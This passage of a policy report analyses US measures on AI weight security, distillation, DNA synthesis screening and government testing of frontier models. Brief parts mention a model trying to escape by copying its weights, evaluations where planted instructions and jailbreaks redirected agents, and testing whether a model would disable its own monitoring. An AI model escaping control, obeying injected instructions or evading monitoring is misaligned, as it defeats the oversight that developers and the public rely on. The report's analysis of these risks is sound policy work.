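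Gillibrand's list suggests that security measures can serve safety in ways beyond preventing theft. A limit on outgoing traffic stops a two-terabyte transfer whether a spy or the model itself started it. Strong defenses against China also give a developer some protection against a model that tries to escape, and an advocate can address both threats in one provision without stretching the meaning of security.

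### Copying a model through its outputs

None of these protections prevent distillation, because a rival can pose as an ordinary customer and train its own model on the answers without obtaining the original weights. The imitation is usually weaker than the original but far cheaper to build.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and training their own models on the outputs. That is an average of under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without raising suspicion. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House select committee on China that month.

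People disagree about whether this counts as theft. The companies' terms of service forbid it, but distillation is a standard technique that developers use on their own models, and critics point out that American companies trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic argued that distillation is a safety risk because copies may lack the original's safeguards. That's a fair concern, although it applies to any capable model whose developer is careless.

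The defenses also differ from those for weights. A developer can verify customers' identities, look for coordinated accounts and hide the reasoning a model produces before its answer. The House and Senate playbook bills might have covered some of this, since both defined technology theft to include "exploitation of public interfaces," but Section 6601 has no such definition. The export restrictions on model access that officials used in June 2026 are more directly relevant to the problem than any weight-security rule.

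The dispute gives advocates of safety rules a vivid example to show Congress of Chinese companies benefiting from American work. But the obvious response is to punish those companies, which would not impose any requirements on American developers or make their weights more secure.

The methods that make models better are also hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. Some methods are simple enough to pass on in a short conversation. Anyone who mainly wants to preserve the American lead should care about protecting these methods nearly as much as protecting weights. There is more reason to put weights first if the main fear is a dangerous model in the wrong hands, because a thief who steals a method still has to build a model with it.

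### Where safety and rivalry part ways

The sharpest disagreement is over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND's researchers excluded these models because there is no point in protecting public weights from theft.

The Trump administration promotes open models for much the same reason it wants to protect closed ones. In its AI Action Plan, it says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in business and research around the world. It leaves the decision to publish a model "fundamentally up to the developer." *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, read the plan as making open models a national security imperative.

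The United States can compete with China's open models without giving away its own most dangerous ones. It could publish models that are useful but not especially dangerous, and guard the few that could help someone attack a power grid. RAND similarly wrote that the decision to publish a model should depend on whether its risks justify controlling access to it.

None of the four measures assigned anyone to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, so a company could in principle spend millions protecting a model's weights from theft and then post them online. A developer could have avoided the export control's license requirement by publishing the weights. In Section 1513, Congress required the Pentagon's framework to cover the risk of theft but didn't mention publication.

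Someone focused on rivalry with China can defend publishing a model's weights if the model wins users away from Chinese ones. A safety advocate can't, at least for a model that could help make a biological weapon, because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall it. The two therefore share an interest in preventing theft only if the developer has decided to keep the model closed.

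Even for closed models, securing the weights protects only against theft. A developer could reach level 5 and still sell access to a model that helps a customer break into a hospital's network. The only way to find that out beforehand is to test what the model does.

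## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs materials to act on it. To build a virus from scratch, they would need DNA or RNA made to order, which laboratories buy online from specialist companies. Synthesis screening, in which those companies check each order and the customer's identity, can therefore reduce the harm from a misused model without changing the model.

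The Trump administration's Action Plan used its strongest language on screening synthetic DNA orders. In November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline, the administration issued a policy with penalties for laboratories that take federal research money, but not for AI developers.

### How a company screens an order

An order is a string of letters, each standing for one of the four chemical units (nucleotides) of DNA. The company's software compares the string with databases of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. It also works out which proteins the DNA could produce and compares those, since different DNA sequences can encode the same protein.

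If the software finds a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, a human expert reviews the order. Under a protocol that several leading companies adopted in 2009, the expert can accept the order, accept it after checking the customer more closely, or reject it. A match alone isn't enough reason to reject an order, because a laboratory developing a flu vaccine, for example, may have a good reason to buy part of a flu virus.

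The company also verifies the customer's identity. Warning signs include a stated use that doesn't fit the customer's job, or an unusual payment or delivery method. If the company can't resolve its doubts, federal guidance advises it to contact the FBI. The first guidance, issued in 2010, recommended keeping records for eight years. Prosecutors have that long to bring a case for illegally possessing a biological agent, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

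An hour of expert review could easily use up the revenue from a DNA order. DNA can cost as little as seven to nine cents per unit, according to *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026), so a gene 1,000 units long might bring in $70 to $90. Companies that screen carefully therefore have a commercial reason to want a law that covers everyone, because they are at a disadvantage against those that don't.

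### Why AI raises the stakes

AI can give more people the expertise to misuse DNA. Christine Wormuth, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), wrote in June 2026 that AI outperforms many virologists with PhDs on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. AI can also redesign a dangerous protein so that software searching for known sequences may miss it.

In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical material. Some scientists have long doubted that cheap DNA adds much danger, since building a working virus takes practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions. A patient AI tutor weakens that argument, although it can't do the laboratory work for a beginner.

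### How well screening works

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a tiny, harmless piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. The story embarrassed the industry, and seven companies formed a biosecurity consortium that summer.

A much larger exercise in 2024 suggested that the problem remained. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 filled the orders. The researchers had designed the orders to probe for weaknesses, so some of those 36 may have screened them and missed the danger. The result suggests that a company can truthfully say it screens orders and still miss a dangerous one.

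In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that some DNA screening tools missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97 percent of the versions that the researchers judged most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not say how many would have been harmful.

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, then tested four updated tools on shorter pieces of such proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two of them reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and that newer versions of the other two improved. The software can evidently keep up for now, but Horvitz still saw an urgent need for other methods.

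Better screening software helps only if suppliers use it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 companies worldwide are known to sell synthetic DNA or RNA, and that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), sets a goal of having more than 80 percent of companies screen both orders and customers.

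### The 2024 framework

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write screening standards and federal agencies to make them a condition of research grants. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers had to follow it only if they wanted to sell to those scientists.

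This indirect approach had a sensible basis. Federally funded scientists buy so much DNA that few large suppliers can afford to lose their business, and a supplier may find it simpler to screen every order than to screen only the orders from those scientists.

The requirements would take effect in two stages, as described in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. From April 26, 2025, suppliers would screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more. From October 13, 2026, they would screen for sequences as short as 50 nucleotides and for a wider range of dangers.

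The framework was weak on verification because suppliers only had to declare that they complied. Biden had ordered NIST to develop technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests, but neither had finished when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

OSTP had also narrowed the framework before it took effect. The April 2024 version covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism or toxin. That September, after hearing from people in the field, OSTP limited the final version to genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity, according to Epstein and colleagues. The change may have had good scientific reasons, but it shows that a rule can lose some coverage through ordinary consultation, without any argument about China.

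### A stronger replacement, 15 months late

On May 5, 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework, with stronger enforcement. It also called for legislative proposals within 180 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed that call in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) because the group wanted Congress to authorize rules for laboratories without federal funding.

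In July, the Action Plan called for required screening and enforcement, repeating an order that Trump had already signed. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces the funding condition to Biden's order.

The plan also proposed a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. A supplier normally sees only its own orders, so it can't tell whether a customer is spreading suspicious purchases across several companies. Hopkins wanted an independent body to run the system so that suppliers could not read each other's orders. It expected this to require money from Congress.

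The August deadline passed without a new framework. In a letter dated June 24, 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress (Senator Ossoff's office, 2026). The White House issued the new policy that November.

| Date | What happened or was due |
|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden's AI order calls for a screening framework |
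| April 29, 2024 | OSTP releases the framework |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order |
| April 26, 2025 | First stage of the framework due to begin |
| May 5, 2025 | Trump orders a revision or replacement within 90 days |
| July 23, 2025 | Action Plan calls for required screening and enforcement |
| Early August 2025 | Replacement due |
| October 13, 2026 | Second stage of the old framework due to begin |
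| November 5, 2026 | White House issues the replacement |
| October 2027 | Replacement due to be fully in force |

The new policy requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory) from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified. They must also check who is buying, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. The Department of Health and Human Services will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

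The policy improves on the 2024 framework in the ways that matter most for enforcement. NIST will run its own tests of suppliers and screening software instead of relying on companies' word. New benchtop machines will have to refuse any job that verified software hasn't approved. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

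Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do a lot of work quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding," so an administration or Congress could weaken it without changing its text.

Esvelt found some of the key terms vague and pointed out that the policy covers only people with federal funding. By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Even that figure may understate the problem, because a terrorist doesn't need to work at a research institution. The policy would stop such a buyer only if suppliers chose to apply the same checks to everyone.

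Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that benchtop machines already in use remain a risk, since manufacturers don't have to replace them or buy them back. Gronvall also noted that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The old framework's tougher stage would have begun in October 2026, so even if NIST meets every deadline, full protection will arrive about a year later than Biden's OSTP had planned. That delay is reasonable for a system that works better, provided that the government builds it.

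### Bills that would bind the sellers

Only Congress can readily close the gap for private buyers, and members have tried to since at least 2023. That July, Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced the Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act. Three days later, Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) describes as the first proposal for mandatory screening standards.

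In 2024, Representatives Yadira Caraveo, a Colorado Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, introduced a bill on technical standards for screening. None of these bills became law before that Congress ended. McCormick tried again in April 2025 with Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat.

The main Senate proposal is now the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, from Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for every company, foreign or domestic, that sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to people in the United States.

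| Question | White House policy, November 2026 | Cotton–Klobuchar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty? | Laboratories with federal life sciences funding | Sellers of synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesizers to US customers |
| Legal instrument | Funding condition | Statute |
| Risks | Misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA | Misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA, especially to cause a pandemic |
| Penalty | Loss of funding for up to five years | Damages of up to $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual, and court orders |
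| Who can check compliance? | NIST | Commerce, through audits and tests at random times |
| How easily undone? | A later administration can revise it | Congress has to repeal it, but Commerce decides many of the details |

The bill would also create a system for detecting suspicious purchases across suppliers and require Commerce to review its rules at least every two years. To limit the burden, it would allow faster review for universities with good records and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

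Supporters of screening cite both safety and competition. In his office's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), Senator Cotton said American biotechnology was "too important to fall into the hands of bad actors" and criticized outdated federal policies that hold it back. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that screening would give compliant companies an advantage because suppliers that refused to screen would lose access to the world's largest market.

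The competitive argument is stronger for DNA screening than for most AI rules. American buyers make an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American. A screening mandate would therefore help one American industry directly. But it could protect large DNA suppliers from smaller rivals, a risk that Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge.

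On June 3, 2026, scientists, security experts and former officials published an open letter calling for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The signatories included leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives may well have been sincere, since screening reduces the harm their models could cause, but they were endorsing a law that would impose duties on other companies.

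The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in January 2026. The House also has a bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and NTI is already urging sponsors to combine the two and aim to enact the combined bill early in the next Congress. NTI wants that bill to direct NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

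### Whether the China argument mattered

In December 2006, a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended what is now the central idea of the November policy, tying research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. The board worried that people could use synthetic DNA to make dangerous pathogens. Scientists had shown in 2002 that this was possible by building poliovirus from published data. Congress had already made unauthorized synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime in a 2004 law on terrorism.

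Screening has also had support from both parties for years. Trump's first administration began reviewing the federal guidance in 2018 and asked for public comments in 2020, and Biden's administration completed the revision. In April 2024, five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter urging the White House to make screening mandatory.

Federal activity on screening increased sharply as rivalry with China grew. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. But they attribute the increase to the pandemic, advances in AI, intelligence on foreign biological weapons programs and the industry's willingness to accept rules. The intelligence assessments cover Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and they concern biological weapons rather than a technology race.

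The China argument is clearest in the Cotton–Klobuchar bill. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) reports that the bill's opening findings warn that the United States risks "losing its biotechnology leadership to foreign adversaries," and that the bill draws on recommendations from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Cotton also warned about China's biological threat after federal agents found an illegal laboratory run by Chinese nationals near Las Vegas. This language may have made it easier for him to lead the bill, but Republicans had already supported mandatory screening. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector, though it still hasn't passed.

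The lack of a strong argument that screening would help China overtake the United States probably mattered more. When Maryland considered certifying DNA suppliers in 2021, with fines of up to $1,000 a day, the Maryland Tech Council objected that the subject needed federal rules rather than a patchwork of state laws. It did not need to claim that screening would hand an industry to China, which would be hard to argue when leading American suppliers already screen orders and want their competitors to do the same. Advocates of frontier AI rules can't count on similar support from the companies they want to regulate.

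Rivalry with China could make screening less effective, because suppliers in different countries sometimes need to warn each other about suspicious customers, and mistrust between the two governments makes that harder. Large Chinese suppliers, including BGI, have joined the industry's international consortium and say they screen orders by its standards, even though China has no national screening policy.

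## Government testing of frontier models

Screening DNA orders can stop someone from acting on a model's dangerous advice, but finding out whether the model gives such advice requires testing it, preferably before the public can use it. Federal testers have had access to some unreleased frontier models since 2024, with their developers' consent. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of cyberattacks in April 2026, the Trump administration signed testing agreements with more companies and set up a second, classified process. Neither the agreements nor the classified process requires a developer to hand over a model.

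### How a test works

Testers need the developer to give them access to a model if its weights are private. Anyone can download a model with public weights, but by then it is too late for a pre-release test. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's open-weight model V4 Pro by running it on cloud computers. The staff checked their setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

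The testers then give the model tasks. One of CAISI's sets has 285 hacking puzzles, in which the model must break into a practice system. In another, PortBench, the model rewrites a program in a different programming language. CAISI keeps PortBench private so that developers can't train their models on it. In both sets the model works as an agent, which means it can run a command, look at the result and try something else until it succeeds or uses up its token budget.

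For a fair comparison, every model gets the same budget and the same supporting software. CAISI combines the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has odds about 12.5 times (3^2.3) as high as V4's. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance.

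The last step is a report, which the public may never see. Under their 2024 agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Scores show only what the testers managed to get a model to do. An attacker with a bigger budget or better tools may get it to do more, so a high score on a hacking test is stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

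### CAISI's budget, staff and powers

CAISI cannot demand a model, delay its release or fine its developer. The center was renamed in the autumn of 2026, after Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI. Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes voluntary agreements and a focus on "demonstrable risks," and limits the center to leading unclassified tests.

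The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that calls the center "tiny." GPT-4 reportedly cost about eight times the center's annual budget to train.

Its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and reportedly lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director.

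The White House has also sought a closer role in the center's work. In October it was planning to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others thought the change might bring the center more attention and money.

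CAISI can draw on expertise elsewhere in government. In November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The first members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together on subjects such as nuclear, chemical and biological security. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Biden's Commerce Department had presented the taskforce as a way to maintain American leadership in AI, so this language was in use before Trump returned to office.

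On May 5, 2026, Commerce announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. The agreements let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterward and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Axios called this a sharp change from an approach that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails in order to beat China.

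The program grew from two companies to five under an administration that had scrapped mandatory reporting of test results. That is a real gain in coverage, but a company that dislikes the terms can still refuse to take part.

### Published results on Chinese models

The Action Plan requires CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. The first appeared on September 30, 2025, and compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

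The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In one test, the evaluators planted malicious instructions to see whether an AI agent would drop its user's task and follow them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model did so 12 times as often as agents built on the American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords in a simulation. When the evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique to get around the models' safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

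Later evaluations found that Chinese models were improving. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was a modest advance on DeepSeek's best model. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, it scored 93.1 percent on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8, but solved only 40 percent of the problems in a hacking test, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

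The V4 evaluation, released in May 2026, put DeepSeek about eight months behind the American frontier. These are some of the scores behind that estimate:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
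| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks, some of them private, before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which scores to put in its report. This difference is a good argument for outside testing in general, since American developers also choose which scores to publish.

The eight-month figure depends on what CAISI counts. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields, and V4 was close to the American models in science and mathematics but well behind in hacking, programming and abstract reasoning. The gap would be larger for someone who cares mainly about cyberattacks and might not exist for someone choosing a mathematics tutor. Outsiders also can't check private tests for mistakes.

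Some of the measurements concern politics more than safety. CAISI counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese and 7 percent in English. This result could help a newspaper or school decide whether to rely on the model, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could help someone build a weapon. CAISI's published summaries contain no matching test for American government talking points.

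Lutnick said the first evaluation made it clear that "American AI dominates," and he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted." In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But by May 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American alternative on five of seven benchmarks, and CAISI listed this among its key findings even though it doesn't help American companies sell their products.

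### Whether testing turned away from American models

By December 2026, NIST had listed five evaluations of Chinese developers' models since the center was renamed: two for DeepSeek, two for Z.ai, and one for Moonshot AI. These evaluations used American models as the standard for comparison. NIST also listed a joint exercise with the British institute, but no similar series on American models. In late 2024, by contrast, the center published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models that it had run with the British institute.

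Some of this change has innocent explanations. Anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results without the developer's permission, whereas an American company that gives the government access to an unreleased model will want its secrets kept. The center also had instructions to report on Chinese models. But the 2024 reports show that it could publish something about American models when it and the companies wanted to.

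CAISI probably kept testing American models, because the agreements provide for it and companies kept signing them. The shift is clearest in what the public can see, and less openness is a form of dilution even if the private tests are excellent. A customer can look up how often DeepSeek's model followed planted instructions in 2025, but there is no similar federal report on OpenAI's latest model.

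In August 2026 members of Congress started asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. In November the Associated Press wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list includes an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August, and two recent guidance documents. One is about preparing for incidents during training and testing. The other, open for comment until February 2027, is about measuring "uplift," or how much AI adds to what people can do.

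### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the second testing process to the security agencies. In its opening section, Trump wrote that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation." He also promised a cybersecurity effort that enhances the country's "global AI dominance."

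1. **A secret test.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking and related skills. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, but did not have to put it in charge of anything.
2. **A decision by the NSA director.** After consulting other officials, the director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model." A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
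3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners."
4. **Early access for those partners.** The developer and the government choose the partners together. The aim is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than that. Suppose a company gives the government a model on March 1 and trusted partners receive it on March 31. If the partners spend two weeks using it to find and fix flaws in banking software, the public release comes in mid-April. The order doesn't set a length for the partner stage.

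It also doesn't say what should happen if the model is too dangerous to release. The main response to a model that is good at hacking is to let defenders use it first. This makes sense for cyberattacks, because the model that finds a flaw can also help fix it. It would make less sense for biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus.

Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from citing the section as authority for a license, but it does not stop them from restricting a model under another law. Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company can't rely on it to challenge a slow review or a refusal to accept one of its partners.

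### From 90 days to 30

Frazier and Rozenshtein's detailed account shows that the 90-day review in the draft Trump declined to sign on May 21 was already voluntary, so the main concession in the version that replaced it was the shorter wait. Some less detailed accounts describe the review as mandatory. The technology website Tech Jacks Solutions, for example, says voluntary sharing replaced a compulsory 90-day check.

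Press reports named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks among those who called Trump about the order, but the White House has not confirmed the calls. The rewriting seems to have started quickly, since government records include a new seven-page draft dated May 24, three days after the canceled ceremony, with notes on a discussion of legal authority.

The length of the wait matters to someone who accepts the race argument. If the American lead over DeepSeek is eight months, as CAISI estimated, a 90-day wait could use up more than a third of it, and a 30-day wait about an eighth. But a company can train its next model while it holds back a finished one, so the delays don't add up from one model to the next. The company does lose sales and user feedback during each wait. A review that runs alongside the company's own final tests may add almost no delay.

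### The framework the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House went over the final version with selected companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among them. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, Fortune reported. The White House said it would not publish the framework.

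According to leaked contents reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither term is clearly defined. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. These precautions matter because each additional copy of an unreleased model is another one a spy could steal. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

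Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but it does little about the risks of earlier in-house use.

The framework excludes open models. If an American company plans to publish the weights of a model that is excellent at hacking, the framework gives it no reason to show the model to the government first, even though this is the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The Action Plan promotes open models as a way to compete with China, and that goal seems to have narrowed this security measure.

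Smaller companies complained instead about the framework's secrecy. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears in the industry that companies would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) first reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. They argued that secrecy protects the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without knowing what the framework says, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

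On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. It sought the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis, as described in its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On October 30, the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none, saying disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security."

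The government had to describe the records it withheld, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes those descriptions. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 records, nearly all emails to AI laboratories, name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials took those names from confidential customer lists, so the companies seem to have had a large part in choosing who got early access.

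The first of these emails dates from June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving partners before they had settled the rules for approval. On June 26, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for secrecy. No public version of the framework appears to have been released by early December.

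### The six questions applied

| Question | CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Executive Order 14409 and its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty? | No developer by law; five companies have agreed to take part | Federal agencies; developers can choose to take part |
| Legal instrument | Voluntary agreements | Executive order and an unpublished framework |
| Risks | Mainly misuse, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Misuse for cyberattacks |
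| Penalty | None | None in the order |
| Who can check compliance? | No legal duty to check; CAISI tests the models | No legal duty on developers to check; the NSA and other agencies assess the models in secret |
| How easily undone? | Commerce has already renegotiated the 2024 agreements | A president can revoke the order, and officials can change the framework without telling the public |

The order's narrow list of risks is the easiest of these weaknesses to miss. The benchmark measures cyber ability, so a model could in principle give excellent help with growing a dangerous virus without becoming a covered model. In practice, a general-purpose model that is good at biology will often be good at hacking too, so it may pass the threshold anyway. The leaked definition mentions national security risks in general, which could let officials look at more than hacking, but the order doesn't require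 them to test for anything else.

CAISI's agreements partly fill the gap for biology and chemistry, but neither program is well suited to testing for loss of control. A test of hacking skill can show whether a model could break out of its developer's systems, but not whether it would try. Testers would need different experiments for that, such as giving the model a chance to disable its own monitoring.

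Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies in a separate memorandum to make sure the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." The administration evidently accepts that control matters when the government is the customer, but it has not required developers to show the public that their systems are controllable.

### Fixing the order or building on it

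In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepted the order's goals but objected to how much it leaves to the NSA. The agency helps set the standard, and its director decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The federation proposed bringing in research centers that work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. These centers already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

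The research centers could catch technical mistakes, but the Pentagon sponsors them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Published criteria for early access might help more, because a small electricity company could see whether it qualified and a reporter could ask why a president's friend had received access.

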